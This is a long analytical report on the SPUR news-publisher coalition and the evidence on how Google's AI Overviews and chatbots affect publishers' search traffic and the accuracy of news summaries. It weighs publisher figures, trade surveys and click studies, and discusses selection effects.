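# The evidence behind SPUR's complaints about AI summaries, search traffic and news accuracy

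## What SPUR's founders said and how AI answers affect news publishers

The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR, is a non-profit group of news organisations that wants common rules for the use of journalism in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Five British news organisations launched it on 26 February 2026: the BBC, the Financial Times (FT), the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph. Search engines used to answer questions about current events with a list of links, but readers now often get a few written paragraphs, either at the top of Google's results page or from a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Publishers complain that people who read these AI answers may never visit the site that did the reporting, and that the answers may misstate what the site reported.

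The coalition soon spread beyond Britain, and SPUR announced 30 new members at an industry congress in Marseille. By October 2026 it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including the New York Times, Agence France-Presse and the Economist, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

### The open letter

The heads of the five organisations introduced SPUR in an open letter to other media leaders, which InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* reproduces in full. The signatories were Tim Davie of the BBC, Jon Slade of the FT, Anna Bateson of the Guardian, David Rhodes of Sky News and Anna Jones of the Telegraph. They wrote that AI is changing how content is "created, distributed, discovered and monetised". They said that their reporting and archives have become basic training material for AI systems, and that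 developers have scraped this material (copied it with automated programs) and reused it without any common standard for permission or payment. In their view, this weakens the economic model that pays for journalism. They also said that the public may lose confidence in both the news and the technology because it is unclear how AI answers come about.

The coalition set itself six tasks: write shared standards, make licensing easier, look for gaps in the technical tools that protect intellectual property, give AI developers access to valuable content through channels with cleared rights, review existing infrastructure, and make the use of journalism transparent at scale. Granger (2026) reported in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* that the work on standards led in October 2026 to the Content Telemetry Standard, through which the coalition asks AI companies to track when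 they retrieve or cite news content.

SPUR does not bargain for its members and will not set prices, but it may take a view on how to charge. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*, mentioned two options, payment per crawl (each time a program fetches a page) and payment per inference (each time an AI system produces an output).

The letter contains no figure for lost visits and no error rate, and it does not quite complain about lost search traffic or misreporting. Its economic complaint is about unpaid copying, and its complaint about trust is about opacity. Both would stand even if every reader still clicked through to the source and every answer were correct. The word "discovered" comes closest to mentioning search traffic, and "attribution", in a list of urgent questions that AI raises, comes closest to mentioning misreporting.

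SPUR's *Frequently asked questions* are slightly more specific about what AI companies take without payment. They mention training, which builds a model from large amounts of text; fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further text; and grounding, in which a system fetches published material and bases its answer on it. Grounding connects a news article to the summary on a search page.

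### What the founders said elsewhere

The founders' newsrooms reported the launch as a story about copying. The Irish Times' *UK media groups unite to tackle AI ‘scraping’ of journalism* (2026), a reprint of the FT's report, placed it in a dispute over British copyright law. Ministers had dropped a plan to let technology companies train models on any work whose owner did not opt out, and media groups feared new concessions in a government report due by 18 March. Manx Radio's *Sky News forms consortium to drive push for AI standards*, a reprint of Sky's report, also presented the coalition as a response to scraping, and neither article mentions clicks.

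City AM's *UK media giants join forces to curb AI’s use of their journalism* made its own connection between the letter and lost clicks. After describing the letter, it cited research by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank, which reported that people click through to news sites much less often when an AI Overview appears. An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google places on some results pages, usually above the links. In CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), a commentator who sits on the board of Guardian Media Group interpreted the letter as being about publishers' control over their work as well as money.

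However, the founders had complained about clicks in other settings. At a media conference in June 2025, Slade suggested that publishers form a "NATO for news". The Guardian reported that he also described a "pretty sudden and sustained" decline of 25% to 30% in readers reaching the FT's articles through search engines. But part of his case for an alliance was still the cost of keeping scrapers out. Tobitt quotes him as saying that publishers were all spending "an enormous amount of money" on "just trying to hold stuff back".

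The Guardian's owner, Guardian Media Group, makes both complaints in *GMG response*, a submission to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator. In January 2026 the CMA had proposed new rules for Google's search business, including a right for publishers to opt out of AI Overviews. The company replied that people who see an AI Overview are "far less likely to click through to the source". It also rejected Google's August 2025 argument that higher-quality clicks make up for the lost ones, saying that publishers value every human visitor, including those who are only browsing.

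It told the regulator that false information about news events harms a publisher's reputation and public safety. A publisher's only recourse inside an AI Overview is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and Google considers those votes in aggregate. No precedent in English law clearly settles who is liable for a mistake in an AI Overview.

Guardian Media Group did not put a number on its remark about clicks because, it said, publishers without data from the platforms have to rely on outside tools or indirect signals. It was also asking for stricter rules on a company it depends on for readers. The submission is good evidence of what one founder thought was happening to it, but weak evidence of the size of the effect.

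The BBC's public complaints were more about accuracy and consent. It had published audits of AI assistants' answers about the news. In 2025 it threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, for using its content without permission, as IPPR's *Revealed* recounts.

The Telegraph's tone about search was calmer. Three weeks before the launch, *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’* (Tobitt, 2026) listed the paper's search specialist among several in the trade who warned against fatalism about "Google zero", the idea that Google will stop sending publishers any readers. Carly Steven, who runs search for the Daily Mail, said that click-through rates drop sharply when an AI Overview appears, but that the overall effect on traffic had not been that severe. *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (Owen, 2026) reported in November that the Mail's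 owner, DMGT, had taken a seat on SPUR's board, so a publisher can evidently want payment from AI companies without believing that search is collapsing.

### How a search page or a chatbot produces an answer

For years, search engines and publishers had an unwritten agreement. Doug Leeds, co-founder of a separate licensing scheme called Really Simple Licensing, described it to the Reuters Institute as an "implied contract" in which the search engine uses a little of the publisher's content to build its results and sends readers back in return. Academics at SCiDA, a research project on digital competition, describe the same exchange. Publishers let Google's crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, into their sites, and Google Search linked to the pages it found.

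Google also uses these copies to produce AI Overviews. Suppose a newspaper has reported that rail fares will rise by 4% in March, and a reader types "when do train fares go up". Google's crawler has already visited the article and saved a copy in Google's index. Google's software first determines whether to show an AI Overview, and for many searches it shows none. If it shows one, it retrieves pages from the index that seem relevant, sometimes by running several related searches at once. A language model, a program that generates text from patterns it learned in training, then produces a short summary from the question and material from those pages. Google displays the summary above the ordinary results, with links to some of the pages. The reader can learn from the summary that fares will rise by 4% in March without opening the article.

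An AI system can use one fetch of a page for many such summaries. According to Guardian Media Group, a system may store a copy of its search index, perhaps once a day, and ground any number of answers in that copy. A publisher that counts the crawler's visits therefore learns little about how many answers used its work. The same article could also earn one fee if the publisher is paid per crawl, or thousands if it is paid per inference.

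Google's AI Mode is a conversational search page that shows an AI answer instead of the usual list of results. Readers can ask follow-up questions without going back to a list.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity work outside the traditional results page. An assistant may search the web before it answers, in a process similar to the one behind AI Overviews. It may also answer from training alone, in which case it retrieves no articles, has no information from after the date of its training data, and may provide no link to click. Publishers' options also differ between assistants and AI search features. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as features of Google's general search, and the Gemini assistant as a service outside it. Publishers could already use a setting, Google-Extended, to refuse some uses outside search. The AI features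 inside search drew on the crawler that publishers need for ordinary results, and Guardian Media Group asked the regulator to make Google split that crawler in two.

The first complaint is that readers stop after reading the summary and don't visit the newspaper's site. This can happen even when the summary is correct, as in the example. The second complaint is about errors, which arise earlier in the process. The software may retrieve last year's article about fares, or the model may garble a correct article or add a detail that appears on no page. The answer may also credit the story to a newspaper that never ran it.

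Fewer clicks make errors in AI summaries more harmful, because a reader who does not open the article has little chance of noticing a mistake. But a more accurate summary is also a better substitute for the article, so an AI company could fix every error and leave publishers with fewer visits than before. Readers do gain something from AI answers. Leeds, who is trying to get publishers paid, grants that an AI answer is "in many ways" a much better experience than a page of links.

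### What a visit is worth

Referral traffic is the visits a site receives through links on other services. An organic click is a click on an unpaid link to an outside website. The click-through rate is the share of appearances of a link or results page that lead to a click. A zero-click search is one after which the user opens no outside website. Many searches ended this way before AI, since someone looking up a football score, for example, seldom needs to open a website.

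How many visits a publisher loses depends on the fall in clicks when an AI Overview appears, and also on the trigger rate, the share of searches on which one appears. If *t* is the trigger rate, *c*₀ the click-through rate without an AI Overview and *c*₁ the rate with one, then *N* searches bring

*N* × [(1 − *t*) × *c*₀ + *t* × *c*₁] visits.

Steven's two observations at the Daily Mail, a sharp drop in clicks per search and a modest drop overall, are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 10% of 1,000 searches lead to a click without AI Overviews, the publisher gets 100 visits. If AI Overviews then appear on a fifth of those searches and halve the click-through rate there, the publisher gets 80 visits from the unaffected searches and 10 from the rest. Total traffic falls by a tenth, to 90 visits, even though clicks halve where the summary appears. If AI Overviews appear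 on 60% of the searches, the total drops to 70.

The calculation assumes that searches with and without AI Overviews are otherwise alike, which may not be true. If Google shows AI Overviews mainly on simple factual questions, which drew few clicks anyway, comparing *c*₀ with *c*₁ will overstate the loss. This selection effect affects much of the research on clicks.

Publishers earn money from visits in several ways. Advertisers pay when readers see their ads, so each lost visit immediately costs the publisher a small sum. The effect on subscriptions is slower. Most visitors never subscribe, but a newspaper can make its offer only to people who visit, and some of them return often enough to end up subscribing. Some publishers also earn money from sales through their sites.

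Publishers also use what they learn about their readers to sell advertising and decide what to write. The Guardian built an in-house tool, Ophan, that shows all its staff in detail how each article performs, but it has nothing comparable for AI summaries. Guardian Media Group asked the CMA to make Google disclose, among other things, how often AI answers cite a publisher's pages and which queries lead to those citations.

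According to interface, a European technology-policy think tank, publishers that rely on advertising are most at risk from lost visits because their revenue depends on page views, while subscription titles and publicly funded news may cope better in the short term. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) describes the shift as feeling "catastrophic" to publishers that need referrals for their advertising income.

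That describes SPUR's founders rather poorly. British households fund the BBC through the licence fee, so a search that ends on Google's page does not immediately cost it money. But the BBC does lose contact with the people who pay the fee, and a false statement under its name damages the trust that its claim to public money depends on. The FT lives largely on subscriptions. Existing subscribers can go straight to its site, so a fall in search visits mostly reduces the number of potential new subscribers, and the damage to revenue may take years to show. The Guardian has no paywall and carries advertising, but it also has several other sources of income, which Masters of Scale's *The Guardian’s secret weapon against media’s collapse* credits for its resilience. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express and depends far more on advertising, was not a founder. In March 2026 its chief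 executive, Piers North, told staff that the company was talking to SPUR and to similar groups in the United States but had to find "the right fit".

The founders also differed in whether they had licensed their content to AI companies. At the launch, the FT and the Guardian both had deals with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and were among the few publishers that Google paid cash to display their content in AI products. The BBC and the Telegraph had signed no AI licensing deals, Tobitt reported. SPUR does not interfere with such contracts. In OpenAI's announcement of the Guardian deal, Keith Underwood, the newspaper group's finance chief, presented it as recognition of the value of its journalism and a way to reach more people. Other publishers have gone to court. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reported that OpenAI has signed around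 20 deals with publishers and faces a similar number of active lawsuits. Across the industry, the number of lawsuits against AI companies is growing more slowly than the number of licensing deals, according to the Reuters Institute.

A licensing deal can replace some lost income, though it does not bring readers to the publisher's site. It may also influence whose reporting they see. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers to news questions, while neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC at all. IPPR names licensing deals and the BBC's efforts to block AI companies among the reasons. The BBC's absence fits that explanation well, but the Guardian's prominence is harder to attribute to licensing, because its site has no paywall and is therefore easier for AI systems to read even without a contract.

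## Publishers' own figures on falling search traffic

Publishers can count the visitors who arrive from Google, but they have struggled to find out which of them saw an AI Overview first. Stuart Forrest of the magazine publisher Bauer Media told Tobitt in February 2026 that Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, combined clicks on links inside an AI Overview with clicks on ordinary results. Some publishers therefore pay a tracking company to check which of their search terms trigger an AI Overview, and compare click-through rates with and without one. Others compare their total traffic from Google with a year earlier, which produces much less alarming figures.

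### The Daily Mail's 89%

The best-known figure comes from *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*, which DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, sent to the regulator in the summer of 2025. It used data that Authoritas, a search-tracking firm, collected between 18 June and 27 July. When the Mail ranked in the top ten results and Google showed no AI Overview, 25.23% of British desktop searches led to a click. When an AI Overview appeared and the Mail still had a visible link, the rate was 2.79%, which is 89% lower. The fall on mobile phones was 87%, and the American figures were similar.

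These were different searches, so the selection effect applies. Earlier figures from the same newspaper suggest that it may be large. Search Engine Land's *Shocking 56% CTR drop* reports figures that the Mail's Carly Steven gave at a conference in May 2025. When the Mail ranked first, about 13% of desktop searches led to a click without an AI Overview and less than 5% with one. On mobile the rate went from 20% to 7%, so both rates fell by roughly two-thirds.

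The desktop click-through rate without an AI Overview was 13% for the top position in May but 25% for the whole top ten in the summer. This is odd, because lower positions usually draw fewer clicks. One possible explanation is that the later sample contained more branded searches, in which people type the newspaper's name, such as "Daily Mail". These people usually want the newspaper's own site, so a group with many such searches would have a very high click-through rate, and any other group's rate would look low by comparison.

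DMG Media's 89% figure, even if exactly right, is the fall in click-through rate when an AI Overview appears, not the fall in its total search traffic. AI Overviews appeared for nearly 14% of the 5,000 search terms the company tracked in Britain in July 2025, up from 7.5% in April. At a click-through rate of 25.23%, 1,000 searches on which the Mail ranks in the top ten would bring 252 visits if Google showed no AI Overviews. If Google showed them on 140 of those searches, the other 860 would still bring 217 visits and the 140 would bring 4, for a total of 221, a fall of 12%.

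The effect on the whole site is smaller still. In October 2025 Steven told an industry event that more than 60% of the Mail's search traffic came from branded searches and more than 60% of all its traffic came directly to the site, according to Digiday's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*. If AI Overviews don't affect branded searches, the 12% fall applies to at most 40% of search visits, so the Mail loses at most about 5% of them. Search supplies at most 40% of all visits, so the loss across the site is no more than about 2%. Steven could not recall the exact figure for that loss on stage, but she described it as a "very, very low single-digit" percentage, even though click-through rates were by then 80% to 90% lower when an AI Overview appeared.

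This arithmetic wrongly assumes that every search term is equally popular. It also depends on a trigger rate that Google controls. Steven told Tobitt that by February 2026 the rate for the Mail's non-branded terms on mobile had levelled off at around 12% in Britain and 19% in the United States. Under the same assumptions, the Mail would lose 36% of its search visits and 14% of all its visits if Google showed an AI Overview on every non-branded search.

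### What other publishers disclosed

When the actress Sorcha Cusack left the television drama Father Brown in January 2025, the newspaper publisher Reach covered the story in its papers, but it drew fewer readers than they would have expected a year earlier. Reach blamed AI Overviews, according to the BBC's *Publishers fear AI summaries are hitting online traffic*. Reach gave no figure for the shortfall, and interest in a casting story is hard to predict. In the same article, Forrest said he had noticed no drop across Bauer's sites because of AI Overviews. By February 2026 he was reporting a single-digit annual decline in search traffic.

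SPUR's founders have disclosed few figures. The most concrete is still Jon Slade's 25% to 30% for the FT, which covers search visits lost for any reason. In its March 2026 submission to the CMA, the FT argued that AI features change the economics of search where they "substitute for click-through", but it did not quantify the loss. The Telegraph's head of search, Harry Clarkson-Bennett, told Tobitt that AI Overviews had become steadily more common on the paper's main search terms, for instance in health and fitness, but that the paper had "not felt them hugely". He thought subscription titles were safer because a summary is less likely to satisfy their readers.

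Some American publishers have reported much worse declines. The digital publisher Ziff Davis disclosed in November 2026 that its organic Google referrals had fallen about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

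### The trade bodies' surveys

Individual publishers choose when to disclose their traffic figures, and those with poor figures and a case before a regulator have the most reason to do so. Surveys by trade bodies reduce this selection bias a little, because they include members that would not have disclosed their figures publicly.

Digital Content Next (DCN), an American association of about 40 media companies, collected figures from 19 of them for eight weeks in May and June 2025. The median fall in referrals from Google Search, compared with the same weeks of 2024, was 10% overall, 7% for the twelve news companies and 14% for the seven others. *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that the news companies' worst week was that of 25 May, when they were down 16%. Most members' losses were between 1% and 25%, and the figure in the headline of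 Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* is the top of that range.

DCN's chief executive, Jason Kint, called the results "ground truth" and attributed the losses to AI Overviews, but the survey measured only the losses, not their cause. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in mid-May 2024, so nearly all of the weeks in DCN's baseline already had them, and the comparison misses any effect they had at launch. If AI Overviews caused the 10% fall, they did so by spreading to more searches or changing readers' habits over the following year.

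The Professional Publishers Association (PPA), a British body whose members include Condé Nast and Future, sent the CMA evidence about click-through rates in August 2025. Many of its members' brands reported falls of 10% to 25% in a year even where their rankings were stable. It did not say what share of brands "many" was. The examples it chose were more dramatic:

- A lifestyle magazine stayed on the first page of results for a query about how to get rid of a certain insect, but its click-through rate went from 5.1% to 0.6%.
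- A motoring publisher lost 25% of the traffic to articles that ranked first, although its visibility in search rose by 7%.
- A publisher of product reviews saw AI Overviews on 30% to 37% of its search terms, and its click-through rate was 25% to 50% lower when they appeared.

The PPA's evidence is more useful than a simple count of visits because the pages' rankings were stable, which rules out Google having just moved them down its list. As a rough check, multiplying the reviews publisher's trigger rate by its fall in clicks gives an overall loss of between 7% and 19%, close to the range the PPA reported for its members.

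Another British trade body, the Association of Online Publishers, studied eight large publishing groups with a total of 147 websites. Google referrals fell by 7.1% from the first quarter of 2025 to the second, with falls of about 5% for news publishers and 18% for consumer and business titles. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) bases its headline prediction on the assumption that the decline continues at the same pace until the third quarter of 2027. A single quarterly change is a poor basis for such a forecast. Winter and spring differ in ways unrelated to AI, and in this sample traffic to travel articles rose by 22% and to sport by 37%.

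### Chartbeat's panel

Thousands of websites around the world use Chartbeat's software to monitor their readers, so the company can count visits across many publishers, including those with no complaints. The Reuters Institute used Chartbeat's data for its widely quoted finding that Google referrals had fallen by a third worldwide. Several other Chartbeat figures in circulation cover different periods.

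| Period | What Chartbeat counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Year to November 2025 | Google Search traffic to publishers, worldwide | down about 33% |
| Year to November 2025 | The same, United States | down 38% |
| Year to November 2025 | The same, Europe | down 17% |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | Page views from Google Search | down 34% |
| 2024 to 2025 | All page views, weekly average | down 6% |
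| Two years to early 2026 | Search referrals, large publishers | down 22% |
| Two years to early 2026 | Search referrals, medium publishers | down 47% |
| Two years to early 2026 | Search referrals, small publishers | down 60% |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | Google Search referrals | down 40% |

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) gives the figures by size. In this breakdown, large publishers have more than 100,000 page views a day, and small ones have between 1,000 and 10,000. Large publishers' loss of 22% over two years is hard to reconcile with a loss of a third across the panel in one year. Both figures can be right only if small and medium sites supply about half of the search traffic, or if Chartbeat's average gives them extra weight. SPUR's founders are all large, so the 22% is probably the better guide for them. It is also not far from what Slade said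 about the FT.

The most recent update, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), reports the steepest fall. Google referrals fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline. Falls of about 20% and then 40% would leave publishers with slightly less than half of the search visits they had in July 2024.

Total traffic held up much better, at least in 2025. Chartbeat's chief executive, John Saroff, called the 6% fall in page views "well within normal fluctuation", and Axios noted that 2025 had no big elections. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover*, reported that other sources of traffic had made up for the loss. "Dark social", meaning links shared by email or in messaging apps, grew from 7% of traffic to 10%. Internal traffic, meaning readers moving between pages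 of the same site, grew from 38% to about 41%. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reported that both were still growing in September 2026, as were direct visits.

However, clicks within a site do not bring in new visitors, so the 6% fall understates the loss of visits from outside. If total page views fell from 100 to 94 and the internal share rose from 38% to 41%, page views from outside fell from 62 to about 55, or by roughly a tenth.

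Figures for total traffic in 2026 look worse. The twenty largest British news sites lost 26% of their traffic in a year, and none of them grew, according to TechCentral.ie's *British news sites lose 26% of traffic in a year* (2026), which cited Press Gazette's analysis of Ipsos data. In the United States, visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to Flynn and Fischer's *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (2026). That comparison starts in the month of a presidential election, which raises the baseline and makes the fall look larger. Search alone can hardly explain the British losses, which TechCentral.ie blamed on AI search. A site that gets 40% of its visits from search would have to lose 65% of those visits for its total to fall by 26%, and Chartbeat found nothing close to that at large publishers.

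Chatbots have not made up for the lost search traffic. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, but all chatbots together accounted for less than 1% of the page views that Chartbeat traced to a referral. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, estimated that the click-through rate from AI applications to websites without licensing deals fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% at the end of the year. The News Media Alliance, an American trade body, quoted this estimate to the CMA and added that sites with licensing deals had seen a similar trend.

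### Other reasons for the decline

AI Overviews are one of several things that changed in these years, and some of the decline in search traffic began before Google launched them. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the launch came two years into that period.

Google regularly changes how it ranks pages. An update in December 2025 hurt many large publishers, and Clarkson-Bennett called it "pretty poor" for the Telegraph, particularly for articles that earn commission on sales and for evergreen content, which stays useful for months or years. Google has also changed the layout of its results page, and Steven said that videos, forum threads and other boxes now push news links so far down that first place on a breaking story no longer brings the Mail hundreds of thousands of page views. She thinks AI Overviews have worsened an existing problem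 but are not "the root cause" of the Mail's difficulties with search.

People may also be searching elsewhere. Steven mentioned YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, and the UCLA review describes research in which people who adopted chatbots made fewer web searches. Publishers could reasonably blame AI when searches move to ChatGPT, but a right to opt out of AI Overviews would not bring those searches back.

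The best way to separate these causes with publishers' own data is to look at which articles lost readers. An AI Overview can easily explain how to descale a kettle, but Google seldom shows one for a story that broke an hour ago. If AI Overviews are responsible, evergreen articles should lose far more readers than breaking news. A general loss of interest in news, or a move to social media, would not obviously produce that pattern.

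Define Media Group, a consultancy that manages search for American publishers, found that clicks from Google Search to 64 of its clients' sites dropped by 16% in the second quarter of 2024, when AI Overviews launched, and never recovered. Clicks dropped again after Google expanded the feature in May 2025, and by early 2026 they were 42% below their pre-launch level. Define also broke down the traffic of 15 large brands by type of content. Between November 2024 and early 2026, search traffic to evergreen articles fell by 40%, while traffic from all of Google's services to breaking news rose by 103%.

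Almost all of the growth in breaking news traffic came from Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google shows people on their phones without their searching for anything. Traffic from Discover to breaking news rose by 168%, while traffic from ordinary web search rose by only 2%. Search therefore sent breaking news about as many readers as it had in an election month, while evergreen articles lost two-fifths of their search readers. Define, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Winks At News*, attributes the difference to Google having so far kept AI Overviews out of the Top Stories carousel, the row of news articles near the top of the page.

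Other figures in the same data fit this explanation less well. Traffic to the brands' home pages fell by 19%, and traffic to landing pages such as topic pages fell by 48%, a bigger drop than for evergreen articles. People who look for a home page mostly want to visit the site, and a summary is a poor substitute for that. The December 2025 update also complicates the explanation, because it hurt evergreen articles in search shortly before the period ended, and Discover grew most after it.

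The surveys show the same pattern as Define's breakdown. Non-news publishers lost more than news publishers in both DCN's figures and those of the Association of Online Publishers. In the British study, how-to guides lost more than 20% of their Google traffic in one quarter, while opinion pieces gained 4%. Forrest gave an example of how this happens from Bauer's motoring site, Parkers, which people used to visit to find out the boot capacity of a particular Skoda. Bauer buys that information from other companies, nobody disputes it, and he would not expect a reader to make "an unnecessary click" to get it. But he pointed out that some of this content was losing clicks before AI Overviews existed, and that AI Overviews appear on other queries without any meaningful effect, for reasons Bauer does not understand.

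News may also be protected only briefly. DMG Media found that AI Overviews often replaced Top Stories once a story stopped trending, typically after six to nine hours, and that the overviews regularly appeared above Top Stories for entertainment news.

### Google's reply

Google disputes that search traffic has fallen dramatically. In August 2025, its head of search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total organic clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable year-over-year". She also said that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the user does not quickly return to the results. She criticised outside reports for relying on flawed methods, isolated examples and traffic changes that happened before AI features arrived.

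The post contains no click counts, percentages or breakdown by country or type of site. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, noted the lack of data and questioned the baseline. AI Overviews had been running in the United States for more than a year, so a stable year-over-year figure is weak evidence of how their launch affected traffic. DCN's survey has the same problem with its baseline.

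Google's statement and the publishers' figures can both be true. Reid wrote that people were searching more. If the number of searches rises by a quarter and clicks per search fall by a fifth, total clicks stay the same, but a publisher whose articles appear in no more searches than before loses a fifth of its visits. She also acknowledged that traffic was shifting between sites, with forums, videos and podcasts among those gaining. Tobitt reported data from the analytics company Similarweb that give this some support. Google traffic to the 40,000 largest websites in the United States fell by only 2.5% in 2025. Within that total, traffic to the category "newspapers" fell 11% and traffic to "world news and media" rose 4%.

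Google has even less public evidence for its claim about quality. TechWyse's *Google’s Liz Reid Repeats “Bounce Clicks” Argument on Bloomberg* reported that Reid told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in April 2026 that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", visits that end almost at once. Search Engine Journal noted that she again offered no data. If she is right, publishers are losing their least interested visitors, though those visitors may still have seen an advertisement.

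DMG Media tried to check the claim on its own sites by comparing its 100 leading article pages whose search terms triggered AI Overviews with the 100 leading pages whose terms did not, from March to mid-July 2025. Visitors to the first group spent less time on the site and were more likely to leave after one page, the opposite of what Google's argument predicts. But the two groups consisted of different articles. Someone checking the name of a singer's wife will probably leave sooner than someone reading about a murder trial, whether or not Google shows a summary. To remove that difference, researchers have to show or hide AI Overviews at random for the same kinds of search. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment that did this.

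## What observed searches show about clicks when an AI summary appears

Most studies of AI Overviews are observational. Researchers collect searches that people have already made, or look up a list of search terms, and compare results pages that have an AI Overview with those that don't. Unlike publishers' own figures, these studies cover clicks to many websites, and some come from organisations with no case against Google. But the selection effect can distort their results.

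### Pew's browsing records

*Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), by the American research organisation Pew Research Center, covers the 68,879 Google searches that 900 adults in the United States made in March 2025. The participants had agreed to install an app that tracked their browsing. The records listed the addresses of the pages they visited but not their contents, so Pew ran each search again between 7 and 17 April to see whether an AI Overview appeared. It then checked which page the person had visited next.

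People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, against 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the AI Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Adding the two gives 9%, which is 40% lower than the 15% for pages without an AI Overview. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, against 16% of visits to pages without one. In both groups, about two-thirds of the time, people searched again or left for a page that the results didn't link to.

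Pew ran the searches again weeks later, which introduces some error because Google may have shown an AI Overview in April but not in March, or the reverse. If these errors are random, they make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference could be larger than Pew measured. The study also covers websites in general, and only 5% of the links went to news sites, with or without an AI Overview.

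Google called this a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of search traffic", according to The Guardian's *AI summaries cause 'devastating' drop in audiences, online news media told* (2025). Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) reported that Google also repeated its argument about higher-quality clicks. People who let researchers track their browsing may well be unusual, but that would produce a false difference only if it affected clicks differently on pages with and without AI summaries.

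A better reason for doubt is that, in Pew's results, AI Overviews appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words, but on 53% of searches of ten words or more and 60% of searches that began with a question word. Many of the longer searches are probably simple factual questions, which draw few clicks whether or not Google shows a summary.

### How large the selection effect can be

Figures from Scrunch, which sells software for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, illustrate how misleading such comparisons can be. Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse* covers news searches by a panel of volunteers between February and June 2026. Even when Google showed no AI Overview, 13% of weather searches led to a click on a publisher's site, compared with 53% of searches for sports results. Google showed AI Overviews on 59% of the weather searches but only 5% of the sports searches. Scrunch warns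 that it had relatively few searches on these two topics.

Suppose that people make 1,000 searches of each kind, and that AI Overviews have no effect at all on whether they click.

| | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weather searches | 590 | 410 |
| Clicks from weather searches (13%) | 77 | 53 |
| Sports searches | 50 | 950 |
| Clicks from sports searches (53%) | 27 | 504 |
| Overall click-through rate | 16% | 41% |

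In this example, AI Overviews have not reduced clicks to publishers at all. The click-through rate is about 61% lower on searches with an AI Overview only because Google put them mostly on weather searches, which get fewer clicks anyway.

Across all the news searches in the panel, about 20% led to a publisher's site when an AI Overview appeared and about 30% when it didn't. Scrunch then compared clicks on the same query with and without an AI Overview. The difference shrank from 10 percentage points to about 2, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Scrunch concluded that Google mostly puts AI Overviews on searches that never drew many clicks.

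This is a much fairer comparison, but it leaves out every query that always has an AI Overview, and those may be the queries AI Overviews answer best. Scrunch also did not publish the number of searches or a margin of error, so a larger effect is hard to rule out. Scrunch accepts the finding from Agarwal and Sen's experiment that hiding AI Overviews increases clicks to other sites. It has a commercial reason to play down lost clicks, since it tells customers to judge their success by how often AI answers mention them.

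Similarweb data also suggest a strong selection effect. Tobitt (2025), in *How Google AI Overviews is fuelling zero-click searches for top publishers*, reported on the 100 search terms that brought the most traffic to each of 100 large news sites in May 2025. For Mail Online, 68.8% of searches with an AI Overview brought no click to the site, against 54.9% of all searches for its leading terms. But at 35 of the 100 sites, searches with an AI Overview were *more* likely to end in a click than the site's searches overall. For the New York Times in the United States, the no-click shares were 25.2% with an AI Overview and 40.1% overall, though only six of its terms triggered one. These differences probably arise because the terms that trigger AI Overviews vary from site to site, since AI Overviews are unlikely to attract readers to a third of news sites and repel them from most others.

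### Comparisons with the years before AI Overviews

Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, tried to avoid the selection effect by checking how the same search terms performed before AI Overviews existed. For *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, Law (2026) selected 150,000 terms that triggered an AI Overview in December 2025 and 150,000 that didn't. The terms without one were all informational, meaning people use them to find something out. Law then used Google Search Console data to compare how often desktop users clicked the top result in December 2023 and December 2025.

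| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI Overview | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| AI Overview in December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |

Law assumed that without AI Overviews, both rates would have fallen in the same proportion. The terms that now trigger an AI Overview would have had a click-through rate of 7.3% × (3.9 ÷ 7.6), or about 3.7%. The actual rate of 1.6% is 58% lower. The estimated loss was smaller further down the page, at 51% for the second result and 19% for the tenth. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%* (2025) had used the same method and found a loss of 34.5% for the top result. Law interprets the increase as a sign that the problem is getting worse.

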